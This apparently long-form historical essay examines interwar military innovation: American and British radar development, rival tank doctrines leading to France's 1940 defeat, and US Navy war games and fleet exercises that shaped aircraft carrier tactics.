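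Money was very short in the early 1930s, but Allison thinks the bureau also lacked interest in long-range research. Captain Edgar Oberlin, the laboratory's director, complained in 1931 that the bureau thought of radio mainly "as a means of communication". It took up discoveries that improved communication immediately, he wrote, while he could get no support for detecting aircraft. Hooper later admitted that he and his colleagues had not seen the importance of radar in its early stages. Taylor had told them twice about the proposed use, but they didn't think it was worth much.

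Young made the crucial technical suggestion to use pulses. Scientists had been bouncing pulses off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, since 1925. In 1930 Young had considered using this method to detect aeroplanes, but he rejected it because the pulses were too long and an aeroplane is a much smaller target than the ionosphere. He changed his mind after studying key clicks, the short, strong, unwanted bursts that Morse transmitters gave off.

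In March 1934 the job went to Robert Page, a young engineer who worked on it alone. His transmitter sent pulses of about 10 microseconds, with 90 microseconds of silence between them. In principle, this allowed the system to detect echoes from between 1.5 and 15 kilometres away. But his borrowed communications receiver took roughly 100 microseconds to recover from each outgoing pulse, which was longer than the silence. When he tried the system on an aeroplane over the Potomac that December, the echo appeared only as a wobble in the trace of the outgoing pulse.

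His supervisors thought the result was good enough to continue the work. In 1935 Taylor and a colleague lobbied a member of Congress, and Boslaugh reports that the laboratory's direct appropriation rose by $100,000. Page built a proper receiver, got a full-time assistant, and in April 1936 saw sharp, separate echoes. By June he could track aircraft out to 25 miles, and the bureau gave the project its highest priority.

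The transmitting aerial still hung between two towers, so Page's group next had to make the equipment fit on a ship. The group raised the frequency from 28 to 200 megahertz, which allowed a much smaller aerial. Page also invented a switch that protected the receiver during each pulse, so that one aerial could both send and receive. In April 1937 the Navy tried the set on the destroyer *Leary*, where it detected aircraft only out to about 15 miles because the pulses were too weak. Page's group found a stronger transmitting tube that was sold to radio amateurs, who were notorious for overloading their equipment.

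The improved set moved from the laboratory to the battleship *New York* in December 1938 and went through fleet exercises in the Caribbean from January to March 1939. It detected aircraft at up to 48 miles and ships at more than 10. One night it found destroyers making a mock torpedo attack with their lights out, and when the *New York* switched on its searchlights, it lit up the leading destroyer. Twenty production sets followed, and almost all were aboard ships when the United States entered the war.

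Less than five years passed between Page's assignment and that exercise. This does not show that the Navy could have had radar by 1927, because Page relied on tubes that reached the market only in the 1930s. The evidence of neglect is much stronger after 1930, when the laboratory had detected aircraft and asked for help, but the bureau left the work to a few people in their spare time.

### Britain asks about a death ray

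British radar started later and grew out of the need for better air defence. In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, read all 53 files he could find on the subject. He found careful work on fighters and balloons but almost no attempt to ask scientists for help. He warned that without some new method Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years. The ministry set up a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard.

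Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio specialist at the National Physical Laboratory, about a "death ray" that could destroy aircraft or injure their pilots. Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that no aircraft would stay in the strongest beam they could make long enough to give its pilot even a fever. Watson-Watt added that detecting aircraft by radio looked less unpromising, and offered to work out the numbers. His second memorandum, in February 1935, recommended pulses and proposed a way to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

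A few months later a US congressman, James Scrugham, asked the head of the Bureau of Engineering much the same question about energy waves. The admiral doubted that they could stop a battleship and advised against a new study, and the matter ended there. In Britain, the person who received the question had done the calculations and then suggested a better use for radio.

On 26 February 1935 Wilkins parked a van of receiving equipment near the radio station at Daventry in the English Midlands. An aeroplane flew through the station's beam, and the observers could still detect its echo when they judged the aeroplane to be about eight miles away. Rowe, the only official who came to watch, later stressed that the test had shown the presence of an aircraft but not its position. Allison compares the Daventry test with Page's first test ten weeks earlier. The Daventry test was technically closer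 to what Hyland had found by accident in 1930, since the station did not send pulses.

The response was very different, because the committee had been looking for exactly this and the government paid for it with little argument. By September 1935 a small team on the east coast was tracking aircraft at 56 miles, and by the spring of 1939 Britain had 20 stations. The team's task was easier than Page's in one respect, since a station on land can have aerials hundreds of feet high. But Allison gives more weight to how the project began, with a specific threat, senior backing and an organisation that had no other job. Watson-Watt also preferred to send the third-best design into service, because the best would never be ready.

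### Turning an echo into an interception

Radar could detect a bomber, but intercepting it also required getting the report to a fighter pilot quickly. If a report took five minutes to arrive, a bomber flying at 240 mph would have moved 20 miles. Fighters did not carry enough fuel to patrol the whole coast all day.

In the summer of 1936, when most of the radar stations were still only planned, the Royal Air Force began to practise intercepting bombers at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. Light bombers played the raiders. Staff found the bombers' positions by other means and gave the controllers the kind of information radar was expected to provide. The controllers plotted it on a map, chose a course and radioed it to the fighters.

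Working out that course took too long at first, so Tizard suggested a rule that a controller could apply almost by eye. The controller drew a line from the fighters to the bombers, then sent the fighters on a course that made the same angle with that line as the bombers' course did. The two courses formed the equal sides of a triangle, so fighters flying at the bombers' speed would reach the far corner when the bombers did, and faster fighters would get there first and wait. If the bombers turned, the controller drew a new triangle. Exercises like these gave the air force a working procedure before it had the radar chain. Evaluators of AI models could imitate them.

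By 1940 radar operators telephoned their reports to a filter room at the headquarters of Fighter Command. A single station measured distance well but direction badly, so the filter room staff compared the distances from two or more stations and marked where the arcs crossed. They removed duplicates, sorted friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and passed each track to operations rooms, where a controller could order fighters into the air. Because the radar stations faced out to sea, volunteer observers followed the raiders once they had crossed the coast. This system, which consisted mostly of telephones, maps and trained people, made the radar echoes useful. Britain had used parts of it before, when London's defenders tracked German bombers with telephones and a plotting table in 1918.

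The US Army had good radar in Hawaii but only the beginnings of such a system. Just after seven on the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates at the Opana station on Oahu saw an unusually large echo about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the Army's information centre, where the plotters had just gone off duty. The officer who remained was a fighter pilot on his second shift there. He knew American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland, assumed the echo came from them, and told the privates not to worry. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

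Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* suggests that an electronic identification signal, then still in development, would have settled whether the aircraft were friendly. It might have helped, but only if somebody at the centre had the job of checking it and the authority to act. The radar set did everything its designers intended, but nobody at the centre was responsible for knowing which friendly aircraft were in the air, and the Army's fighters were on four hours' notice.

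### What people had and had not foreseen

Taylor proposed in 1922 to find enemy ships in the dark, and the *New York* did so in 1939. The American delay was largely an *uptake failure*, in which someone names the use but the institution does not act on it. Poor tubes account for some of the delay, perhaps most of it before 1930. But the Bureau of Engineering did not have to think of the use itself, because Taylor had described it to them in writing.

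Fighter direction is a better example of an unforeseen use. Taylor's 1922 proposal was a tripwire for ships. The American papers from the early 1930s that Allison quotes cover detecting aircraft and warning of their approach, but nobody in them suggests using the echoes to steer fighters. Even in 1939, the questions Allison lists for the *New York* trials covered warning of attack and controlling gunfire, but not directing the fleet's own aircraft. Page did notice during the voyage that plotting each target by hand was slow and tedious, and Boslaugh reports that Page went home to work on a display that would show all the targets as a map.

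People thought of other uses early, once someone with the right problem heard about the device. William Parsons, a naval gunnery officer, thought of aiming guns by radio echo soon after he arrived at the laboratory in 1933. In 1935 a transmitter weighed about ten tons, but Tizard's colleague Edward Bowen recalled that Tizard was already reasoning that the Germans would turn to night bombing if they lost by day, and that night fighters would then need their own radar.

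In Allison's account, Taylor's letter and Watson-Watt's memoranda contain no hint of the proximity fuze, which Invention & Technology describes as a miniature radar set inside an artillery shell. The fuze sensed the reflection from an approaching aircraft and set off the charge at the right distance, so gunners no longer had to score a direct hit or guess the timing in advance.

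## Why did armies that had tanks disagree about what they were for?

Few of the officers who neglected radar had seen more of it than a wavering needle on a meter, but tanks were much harder to overlook. Hundreds of them had fought by the end of the First World War, and officers could ask the men who had driven them how fast a tank went, what it could cross and what stopped it. In May 1940 France and Germany each had well over two thousand tanks but used them in very different ways, and France collapsed in about six weeks.

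### What everyone had seen by 1918

The idea of the tank appeared in print long before the machine existed. In *The Land Ironclads*, a story for a popular magazine, Wells (1903) describes fourteen or fifteen armoured machines that defeat an army dug into trenches. Each is 80 to 100 feet long and moves on wheels with flat feet around the rim, a design by a real inventor named Diplock. A soldier in the trenches keeps shouting that the machines can't possibly cross, but they do. Infantry on bicycles follow to collect the prisoners, while the general sends two machines behind the enemy's camp to cut off the retreat. Wells got the size badly wrong, but he anticipated massed attacks, infantry following close behind, and encirclement. He was also addressing a real problem, since trenches had already proved important in the Boer War, as Keller and Miller point out in *Commanding the Land Ironclads*.

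The first British tank, the Mark I, weighed 28 tons, carried eight men and averaged two miles an hour. In February 1916, seven months before it went into action, Colonel Ernest Swinton wrote a paper on how to use it. He wanted tanks to crush barbed wire and destroy machine guns so that the infantry could advance, and he called them "purely auxiliary to the infantry". He also advised the army to save them for one great surprise attack instead of using them in "driblets".

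The British army used its tanks a few at a time. On 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme, it had 49 tanks for the attack and planned to send them forward in twos and threes. Only 32 reached their starting points. Nine of those broke down, five got stuck, nine pushed ahead of the infantry and did real damage, and nine followed behind and dealt with Germans who were still holding out. Eleven days later, a single tank drove along 1,500 yards of German trench, firing as it went, with infantry following. In less than an hour, the British captured 370 men and suffered five casualties.

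The massed attack came at Cambrai on 20 November 1917, with 476 tanks, 378 of them for fighting and the rest for supplies, signals and pulling away wire. The British fired no preliminary bombardment, which would have warned the Germans and churned up the ground. Some of the German trenches were more than 12 feet wide and a tank could span only 10 feet, so each fighting tank carried a huge bundle of brushwood on its nose to drop into the gap. A tank could carry only one bundle, so the crews worked in threes and used each other's crossings. The attack advanced up to 10,000 yards in twelve hours, whereas a similar advance at Ypres that year had taken three months.

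By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action. Enemy fire had knocked out 65 of them and 71 had broken down. There were no reserves, and the surviving crews were exhausted. At the village of Flesquières the tanks had got too far ahead of their infantry, and German guns hit them at short range. On 30 November the Germans counterattacked and retook much of the ground. Over the whole battle each side lost roughly 50,000 men.

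An officer could conclude from Cambrai, with equal reason, that massed tanks would break any trench line or that tanks were useful for about a day and got into trouble whenever they left the infantry behind.

### Follow the infantry, replace the horse or attack the headquarters

Swinton's view that tanks existed to help infantry advance had the best evidence in 1918. A tank that accompanies men on foot needs thick armour and a gun that can destroy machine-gun nests. It doesn't need to move faster than walking pace, and it has little reason to travel far.

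Other soldiers saw the tank as a replacement for the horse. At Cambrai the planners still expected mounted cavalry to ride through the gap and capture the town, and 32 tanks towed grapnels to clear the wire for them. The cavalry got little farther than the canal. Britain later introduced a lighter tank, the Whippet, also known as the "Chaser". It had a crew of three and could reach about eight miles an hour. In early 1918 the British army in Palestine, whose cavalry was struggling to round up the retreating Turkish rearguards, sent a mission to France to ask for Whippets. The mission arrived on 21 March, the day Germany launched its spring offensive, and got no Whippets.

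J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the Tank Corps, proposed a more radical use of tanks in what became known as Plan 1919. He argued that an army depends on the will of its commander and his staff: "cut that will off and the ..." According to the extracts in Wikipedia's *Plan 1919*, he wanted Medium D tanks to disorganise the enemy's command behind the trenches. Bad news would spread confusion, which would become panic. Artillery, tanks and infantry would then make a carefully prepared attack on the zone of the enemy's guns, some 10,000 yards deep.

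The tanks used at Cambrai could not have carried out Fuller's plan to attack enemy headquarters. The Mark IV averaged two miles an hour and could go about 15 miles before it needed more fuel. Reaching a headquarters 15 miles behind the front would have taken it seven and a half hours and left it out of fuel. Fuller was relying on the Medium D, a much faster tank that was still being designed, and the war ended before anyone could try his plan.

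He would also have needed radio, which few tanks had. At Cambrai nine special tanks carried wireless sets, and one of them reported the capture of Marcoing within ten minutes of the infantry entering the village, but the fighting tanks had none. An infantry officer who fought in the battle wrote to a friend about the chaos after the first successes, when new orders kept cancelling earlier ones. The officer asked why a senior staff officer should not ride forward in a tank, see what was happening and decide on the spot. German tank commanders worked in a fairly similar way in 1940.

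### Two years of exercises

Britain was the first country to test an independent armoured formation, the Experimental Mechanized Force, which it formed on 1 May 1927. According to the War Office's announcement, printed in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927), the force combined a tank battalion with armoured cars, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. All of them travelled in vehicles. The experiment was meant to test this mixture, because tanks that outran their infantry and guns would have repeated Flesquières on a larger scale.

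Fuller was the obvious commander for the brigade, but he turned the job down, citing a lack of support and too many other duties, according to the Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC*. In Parliament, Viscount Sandon asked whether the war secretary had changed his plan to give the brigade to an officer with relevant experience. Hansard (1927) records the reply that nothing had changed and that Colonel Collins, who was an infantryman, would command the force.

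In large exercises on Salisbury Plain, the force easily outmanoeuvred marching infantry, cavalry and horse-drawn guns. The Royal Air Force showed how aircraft could work with ground troops, and the army tried out radio. The exercises could not show much about how such a force would do against good anti-tank guns or another force like itself.

The army renamed its mechanised brigade the Armoured Force in 1928 and disbanded it in February 1929. The force had been controversial among officers. It was also awkward to pay for, because a mechanised brigade is most useful in a great war, and the government had told the army not to expect one. *The Army Before Last* (Megargee, 2000) describes the "Ten Year Rule", under which the Cabinet assumed from 1919 that Britain would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. The army's main job was to garrison the empire.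 In 1928 the Cabinet made the rule a standing assumption, which remained in place until 1932, and the army's budget kept falling throughout.

Megargee also blames the army for conservatism and confused doctrine (its official account of how to use its equipment). Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, disagrees about the doctrine. He finds British thinking about armour coherent and innovative until 1935, when the army suppressed a new tank manual. The army also gave vehicles to its cavalry regiments instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. Searle argues elsewhere that this compromise delayed a balanced armoured force and sent the army to war with too many light tanks with thin armour and weak guns.

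Searle's later date fits the sequence of events better than the claim that Britain gave up its lead in 1929. The army kept experimenting with tank formations in the early 1930s and had a tank brigade under Percy Hobart from 1934. The idea that tanks should take over the cavalry's role then had a considerable advantage over rival ideas, because the cavalry regiments already existed and needed vehicles to replace their horses.

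### France and Germany in May 1940

France had about as many tanks as Germany by one count and more by another. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, counts roughly 2,430 French tanks available for combat on the western front, against 2,439 German ones. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* puts the French total above 3,200 and the German one at about 2,400. Counts vary with what the historian includes.

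French tanks were not obviously worse than German ones. The French Char B had 40 to 60 millimetres of armour, a 47 mm gun in its turret and a 75 mm gun in its hull. According to the History Learning Site, the best German tanks, the Panzer III and Panzer IV, had no more than 30 mm of armour, and Germany had only 627 of them. Most of the other German tanks were light and would have done badly in a duel with a Char B. The most common French tank, the Renault R35, made sense for someone who agreed with Swinton about what tanks were for. It was well armoured for its size but not much faster than a man on foot, and its weak 37 mm gun was derived from one that infantrymen had carried in the trenches.

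A French turret held one man, the tank's commander. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he had to find the target, turn the turret, then load, aim and fire the gun, all with a poor view of his surroundings. In the German medium tanks, three men shared this work, so the commander could spend his time looking around and deciding what to do next.

He could also hear orders. Every German medium tank had at least a receiver, unit commanders had two-way sets, and Weapons and Warfare counts 135 special command tanks. But four out of five Somua S35s, among France's best tanks, had no radio, according to The National Interest's *France Had a Tank That Could Have Crushed Hitler's Best*. If the plan changed after the attack began, somebody had to find those crews and tell them.

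Turrets and radios are parts of the machine, so the machines did make a difference. But the French designs followed from an idea about how tanks would be used. A tank that advances with the infantry to a line on a map, then waits for the artillery, needs a radio much less than one that may have to change direction during the battle.

The largest difference was in how each army grouped its tanks. Germany put its armour into ten divisions and massed most of them in larger formations. France had three armoured divisions and three mechanised ones, and Doughty describes how it scattered these and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. The French army's war council decided to create the first two armoured divisions only in December 1938, and the first was not ready when war broke out. According to Weapons and Warfare, in 1938 the army had drafted instructions on using tanks, but it kept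 them so secret that General Georges complained in January 1940 that they could not stay secret forever "if one wants them to become sufficiently known".

### Why France turned down the armoured division

French officers had proposed better ways to organise tanks. General Estienne, who had created France's tank force during the First World War, called for an early form of armoured division in 1922, and General Doumenc asked for large armoured units in 1927. The high command instead abolished the separate tank headquarters and put the infantry in charge of tanks.

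According to Doughty, much of the resistance came from politics. French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", an army of citizens who would defend the country when it was in danger. They feared that professional soldiers might turn against the republic or start wars abroad. By 1928 conscripts served only a year, which left little time to learn to operate complicated machines.

In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a book calling for six armoured divisions manned by 100,000 volunteers. He wanted a force that could strike across the frontier as soon as war began, or even before. The proposal alarmed French republicans, and Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called the idea a "menace to peace". The argument became about whether France should have a professional army, and few people gave much attention to what massed tanks could do.

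Some of de Gaulle's opponents objected to armoured divisions precisely because they understood that such divisions were good for attacking. Others thought tanks could only help to widen a breach that somebody else had made, and so failed to see how much the attacking use would matter. The French case is partly an uptake failure, because the first group rejected a use it understood, and Estienne, Doumenc and de Gaulle had all described the formation that France lacked.

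### Did Germany have a plan for lightning war?

Karl-Heinz Frieser, who wrote the official German history of the 1940 campaign, found evidence against the common account that Germany chose the right doctrine, planned a *Blitzkrieg* or "lightning war" around it, and won. He had roughly believed that account when he began his research. In the preface, which The Few Good Men's *The Blitzkrieg Legend by Karl-Heinz Frieser* quotes, he recalls that almost all of some 1,500 books and essays agreed with it. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* quotes a companion preface by Günter Roth, who calls it a myth that the German leadership had planned, prepared and carried out the campaign as a Blitzkrieg.

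On this account, much of the campaign was improvised. A German advance in the north drew strong Allied forces into Belgium and the Netherlands, while the main body of tanks came through the Ardennes forest to the south. General Heinz Guderian broke through at Sedan. His superiors ordered him to halt on 17 May because they were worried about his exposed flanks, but he got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and interpreted it broadly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), the publisher's summary of Frieser's book, adds that both countries had solid military systems and that the French defeat was not inevitable.

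Frieser's argument seriously weakens the idea that German generals had foreseen the whole result, but it has much less effect on the comparison of the two tank forces. Germany had built ten armoured divisions, with their radios and three-man turrets, before the campaign began. These divisions help to explain why Guderian could keep going once he had broken through, but not why the Allies sent so many of their troops the wrong way. If the Allies had kept a strong reserve behind Sedan, the German attack might have failed, and historians might now consider it foolish to have sent tanks through a forest.

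### The man who said he had foreseen it

Basil Liddell Hart, a British captain turned military journalist, did much to spread the simpler story. In his version, he had worked out the new warfare between the world wars, the British and French had ignored him, and the Germans had listened. John Mearsheimer attacked this account in *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988). He argued that Liddell Hart had not grasped the importance of driving deep behind enemy lines, had favoured defence in the late 1930s, and repaired his reputation after the war by coaxing German generals into calling themselves his pupils.

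Jay Luvaas was unusually well placed to reply to Mearsheimer's critique of Liddell Hart, because he had lived in Liddell Hart's house as a young historian. In *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique* (1990), he concedes that Liddell Hart put words into the generals' mouths. He also remembers Liddell Hart reading the proofs of Luvaas's book and insisting that he add the word "deep" before "strategic penetration" in a passage about Liddell Hart's earlier writings. Luvaas couldn't see why the word mattered so much, but he agreed to add it.

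But he also quotes what Liddell Hart published before the war, which doesn't depend on what German generals said after it. In 1925 Liddell Hart wrote that armies could concentrate tanks in large masses against "the communications and command centres" of the enemy. In 1932 he described mobile units that would go round the enemy's flanks, attack his supply lines and manoeuvre against his rear. The Spectator (1989), in a review favourable to Mearsheimer, also accepts that Liddell Hart was a pioneer in the 1920s, though others had anticipated much of his thinking.

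Liddell Hart's influence on the Germans is much more doubtful. One of Rommel's former staff officers told Luvaas that Rommel had often mentioned Liddell Hart and thought well of his writings, but Luvaas points out that this does not make Rommel a pupil. McAleer (2025), in *Book Review*, commends a new biography by Bruce Newsome that presents evidence against Liddell Hart's claim to have invented Blitzkrieg.

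These revisions leave little support for the story that one side saw what tanks were for and the other did not. By 1918 Fuller had described using tanks to attack headquarters, and by 1922 Estienne had asked for an armoured division. People failed to foresee how much tanks used in these ways would achieve once radios, faster tanks and practised crews were available, and Frieser's work suggests that most German commanders failed to foresee it too.

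Armies could not have learned what tanks were for by testing them individually. On a firing range, the French Char B would have beaten most German tanks. To find the German advantage, somebody would have had to set whole formations against each other, change the situation halfway through, and time how long each side took to respond. Britain had begun to do this on Salisbury Plain, and the US Navy was doing something similar with model fleets and aircraft carriers.

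## How did navies discover what aircraft carriers could do?

An aircraft carrier is a ship with a long flat deck where aeroplanes take off and land. The Royal Navy invented it during the First World War, and the United States and Japan were completing their first experimental carriers in 1922. Carrier fleets first fought each other in 1942, but by the mid-1930s American officers had already worked out a lot about how such a battle would go. They did this partly through war games played on a floor in Rhode Island and partly through exercises in which real ships attacked each other with simulated bombs.

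### Eyes for the battleships

At first, most naval officers wanted aircraft to help battleships. Aircraft could look for the enemy fleet, report where shells were landing so gunners could correct their aim, and drive off enemy aircraft trying to do the same. Spotting for the guns was extremely useful. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) describes American war games in which a fleet with aerial spotters could hit its opponent from too far away for the opponent to hit back.

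This was a sensible view of what the aircraft of the time could do. The Tides of History's *IJN Aerial Attack Tactics* (2020) cites their short range as a limit on any attacking role. They also struggled to carry enough weight. In July 1921 US Army bombers sank an anchored German battleship, the *Ostfriesland*, but they flew from land and used 2,000-pound bombs. Under the 1923 war game rules, a carrier's torpedo bomber flew at 95 knots and carried one 1,650-pound torpedo or a 1,500-pound bomb, and a fighter carried 25-pound bombs. There were also very few aircraft at sea. The first American carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that carried eight aircraft.

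Some officers expected much more. In February 1921 Rear Admiral William Sims, the president of the US Naval War College, told a congressional committee that the carrier might one day be "a capital ship more powerful than the battleship". (A capital ship is one of a navy's most important warships.) He also thought that a fleet could not stop torpedo aircraft attacking from several sides at once, according to *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021).

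Sims, an influential admiral, had identified this use before the US Navy had a working carrier. But he could not tell the Navy how many aircraft a carrier needed, how to launch them quickly, or whether the ship should stay near the battleships, so even an officer who fully agreed with him would not have known what to build.

### A battle on the floor at Newport

The War College trained officers by having them fight imaginary campaigns. Two teams gave orders to model fleets, and referees decided the results using detailed rules and chance. Sims had rules for aircraft written soon after he arrived in 1919. The Navy had no carrier in service, so the rules were partly guesses about machines that did not yet exist. The Royal Air Force later did something similar when it practised interceptions before it had its chain of radar stations.

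Under the 1923 rules, a fighter could take off every 15 seconds and a torpedo bomber every minute, but only one aircraft could land every two minutes. Each landing had a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the aeroplane. Two 100-pound bombs would destroy a carrier's flight deck, and early players assumed that only a shipyard could repair it. A carrier could therefore still be afloat but of no further use in the battle.

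In early 1924 the students played a game in which an American fleet, Blue, escorted a convoy from Guam to the Philippines while a Japanese fleet, Orange, tried to stop it. Each side had one carrier. Blue also had 50 fighters that took off from platforms on its tankers, an arrangement the real Navy never adopted. Nobody had designed the game to test carriers, and Orange's main plan was a night torpedo attack by ships. But both commanders soon decided they had to control the air before doing anything else, and each made the other's carrier a main target.

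Orange sent three strikes at the Blue carrier, and Blue's fighters drove them all off. When Blue finally found the Orange carrier, its aircraft dropped 66 bombs and eight hit, wrecking the flight deck. The Orange aircraft already in the air had to ditch in the sea. Blue also lost 17 fighters, which ran out of petrol and ditched because they could not land quickly enough to refuel.

A war game for the class of 1925 set two large American carriers against six small British ones, with about the same number of aircraft on each side. Both American flight decks were soon useless, but two of the British ones survived. Disabling a large carrier took no more bombs than disabling a small one. Friedman reports that players repeatedly concluded that a carrier had to do as much damage as possible with its first strike, because it might never launch another.

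### Why the first strike matters so much

Battleships in a gun battle fire continuously and lose strength gradually, so the losing side can keep hitting back for some time. A carrier attacks in bursts because its aircraft need to leave together, or the first to take off will waste fuel circling while they wait for the others. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, this is why Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in two "pulses", each with about half the available aircraft.

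A small example shows why the size of a pulse matters. Suppose two fleets have four carriers each, and every carrier can launch eight bombers with one bomb each. One in eight bombs hits its target, about the rate in the 1924 game, and two hits wreck a flight deck.

Two equal fleets have four carriers each. One fleet finds the other first and sends all 32 of its bombers, which score four hits and wreck two decks. The enemy's two working carriers then send 16 bombers, which score two hits and wreck one deck. After this exchange, the fleet that struck first has three working carriers and its enemy has two.

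If the fleet that strikes first has 16 bombers per carrier, it sends 64, scores eight hits and wrecks all four enemy flight decks. Doubling the first strike doubles the damage and also removes the bombers that would have hit back. If the fleet that strikes second has the larger air groups instead, its two surviving carriers can still send 32 bombers and wreck two decks. Each side then has two carriers left, so the extra aircraft have made up for being found first.

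These figures are averages, and they assume that no hit is wasted. If each bomb has an independent one-in-eight chance of hitting, 16 bombers will wreck a particular deck only about 61 per cent of the time. On average, the doubled strike would then wreck between two and three carriers and leave the enemy about 12 bombers for its reply, while the smaller strike, aimed at two carriers, would leave it about 22. The example ignores defending fighters, anti-aircraft guns and the real possibility that the bombers never find the enemy. But a commander who accepted this rough arithmetic would want to put many aircraft on each carrier, launch them quickly and find the enemy first.

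### Forty-two aircraft on a coal ship

Captain Joseph Reeves was an expert on battleship gunnery who studied at the War College and then ran its tactics department. He almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the 1924 game, in which 17 of Blue's fighters fell into the sea. In October 1925 he took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons. Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, reports that Reeves was surprised to learn that the *Langley* had never had more than six aeroplanes in the air at once.

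The *Langley*'s crew followed the British method, which required an empty deck for each landing. The crew had to move each aeroplane to a lift and lower it into the hangar before the next one could land. In December 1925 it took 35 minutes to recover ten aeroplanes, which counted as excellent. At that rate, recovering 42 aeroplanes would have taken almost two and a half hours, and the last pilots would have run out of fuel.

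Reeves had his crews push each aircraft to the front of the deck instead and leave it there. A wire barrier across the deck protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land, and cables stopped the incoming aircraft before it reached the barrier. When all the aircraft had landed, the crew rolled them to the back of the deck, ready to take off again. By August 1926 a landing took about 90 seconds. The hangar no longer limited how many aircraft the ship could carry, because many could stay on deck. In April 1928 the *Langley* left San Diego with 36 aircraft on its flight deck and six below.

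Not all the pilots welcomed this. They already thought the small deck was dangerous, and Reeves, who was not a pilot, wanted them to land facing a row of parked aeroplanes. Friedman agrees that the new method was much more dangerous than the old one, but says Reeves understood why the extra risk was worth taking.

The games may have led Reeves to the idea. The timing fits, and he solved the problem that had caused Blue to lose its fighters. But he left no record of what he thought of those games, so Friedman infers the connection from what Reeves did next. A capable officer might have noticed the slow landings anyway after a week aboard the *Langley*. The games probably did less to give Reeves the idea than to persuade him that the number of aircraft mattered enough to justify upsetting the pilots.

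### The raid on the Panama Canal

The US Navy acquired its first large carriers almost by accident. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but allowed the United States to turn two unfinished battle cruisers into carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. They entered service in late 1927, and each could carry more than 80 aircraft at 33 knots.

The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* both took part in Fleet Problem IX in January 1929. The Fleet Problems were large exercises in which the Navy divided its ships into opposing sides. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) notes that ideas from the War College's work on aviation often shaped these exercises. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, a Blue force with the *Lexington* defended the Panama Canal, and a Black force under Admiral William Pratt, with the *Saratoga*,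 tried to put the canal out of action.

A fuel shortage contributed to the best-known early demonstration of an independent carrier force. Pratt planned to bring the *Saratoga* round by way of the Galapagos Islands with battleships and destroyers, but the Navy could not afford enough fuel to send all the destroyers that way. Reeves, by then a rear admiral, suggested that the *Saratoga* make the run at high speed with only a cruiser as escort, and Pratt agreed.

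On the night before the attack, the *Saratoga* met a Blue cruiser, the *Detroit*, and "sank" it with gunfire. Reeves's own cruiser was running low on fuel, so the *Detroit* was ordered to change sides and escort him. It kept reporting his position to its former admiral, against the rules. The *Lexington* pursued him but couldn't catch up, because the umpires had cut its speed to 18 knots after an earlier encounter with battleships.

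The *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft (83 according to Wildenberg) at 5:48 a.m. on 26 January, 140 miles from the canal. The aircraft reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock and achieved complete surprise. The umpires judged the locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no aircraft to the enemy, although several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

Then Blue's battleships came across the *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" it, and shortly afterwards a Blue submarine "sank" it again. The umpires let it carry on. Later in the exercise, the two large carriers fired their guns at each other from about nine miles away, although they weren't built to fight that way.

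Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, devoted half of his report to aviation and worried about the danger to the carriers. Pratt thought that closing the canal was worth the loss of the ship. Both had a point, since a navy with two large carriers can rarely give one up for a single morning's raid, but the canal was the objective of the exercise and the *Saratoga* had reached it before anyone else.

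The umpires' rulings could overstate or understate what carriers could do. No aircraft had dropped a live bomb on a lock gate, so "destroyed" was an estimate of what bombs would have done. The umpires should also have counted the *Lexington* as sunk when the battleships caught it, but the Navy wanted to keep using the ship, so they ruled it badly damaged. An officer who looked only at which ships were still sailing at the end would have thought carriers were much tougher than they were. The carriers had come close to enemy guns because of bad weather and their aircraft's short range, and longer-ranged aircraft would later make such meetings rarer.

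The Fleet Problems in general had other faults. The Navy was paying for the fuel, so the organisers had to make sure that the two sides met, and officers learned too little about how hard it would be to find an enemy in the Pacific. Commanders could not attempt dangerous night attacks or properly simulate air combat. The games at Newport simulated air combat no better, but they could cover a campaign lasting months, in which a fleet ran out of aeroplanes and pilots.

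Each method also helped correct conclusions drawn from the other. The carrier *Ranger* was designed before the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were in service. Its designers followed the lesson of the games and made room for as many aircraft as possible, accepting a top speed of 29.6 knots and no armour. After the *Saratoga*'s fast run to Panama, that looked like a poor trade-off. The next class of carriers was faster, and its ships had wooden decks that their own crews could repair, because players had lost so many flight decks to light bombs in the games.

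Over the next few years, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* repeatedly hunted each other in these exercises. Wildenberg writes that the carrier that struck first kept winning, and that by the mid-1930s American aviators saw destroying the enemy's flight decks as their first job. The Navy ordered a new kind of aircraft for this job, the scout bomber, which could both find a carrier and dive-bomb it. By 1941 half of the 72 aircraft in a standard American air group were scout bombers, so a captain could send out a search without needing aircraft that could only scout.

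### Small air groups in Britain, massed carriers in Japan

In 1921 Sims told Congress that the British were far ahead in naval aviation. For most of the interwar period, Britain had more carrier tonnage than the United States but flew far fewer aircraft from its carriers. British crews kept clearing the deck after every landing, and the navy counted only the aircraft that would fit in the hangar toward a carrier's capacity. Friedman argues that the Royal Navy accepted small air groups because it still saw carriers mainly as support for its battleships.

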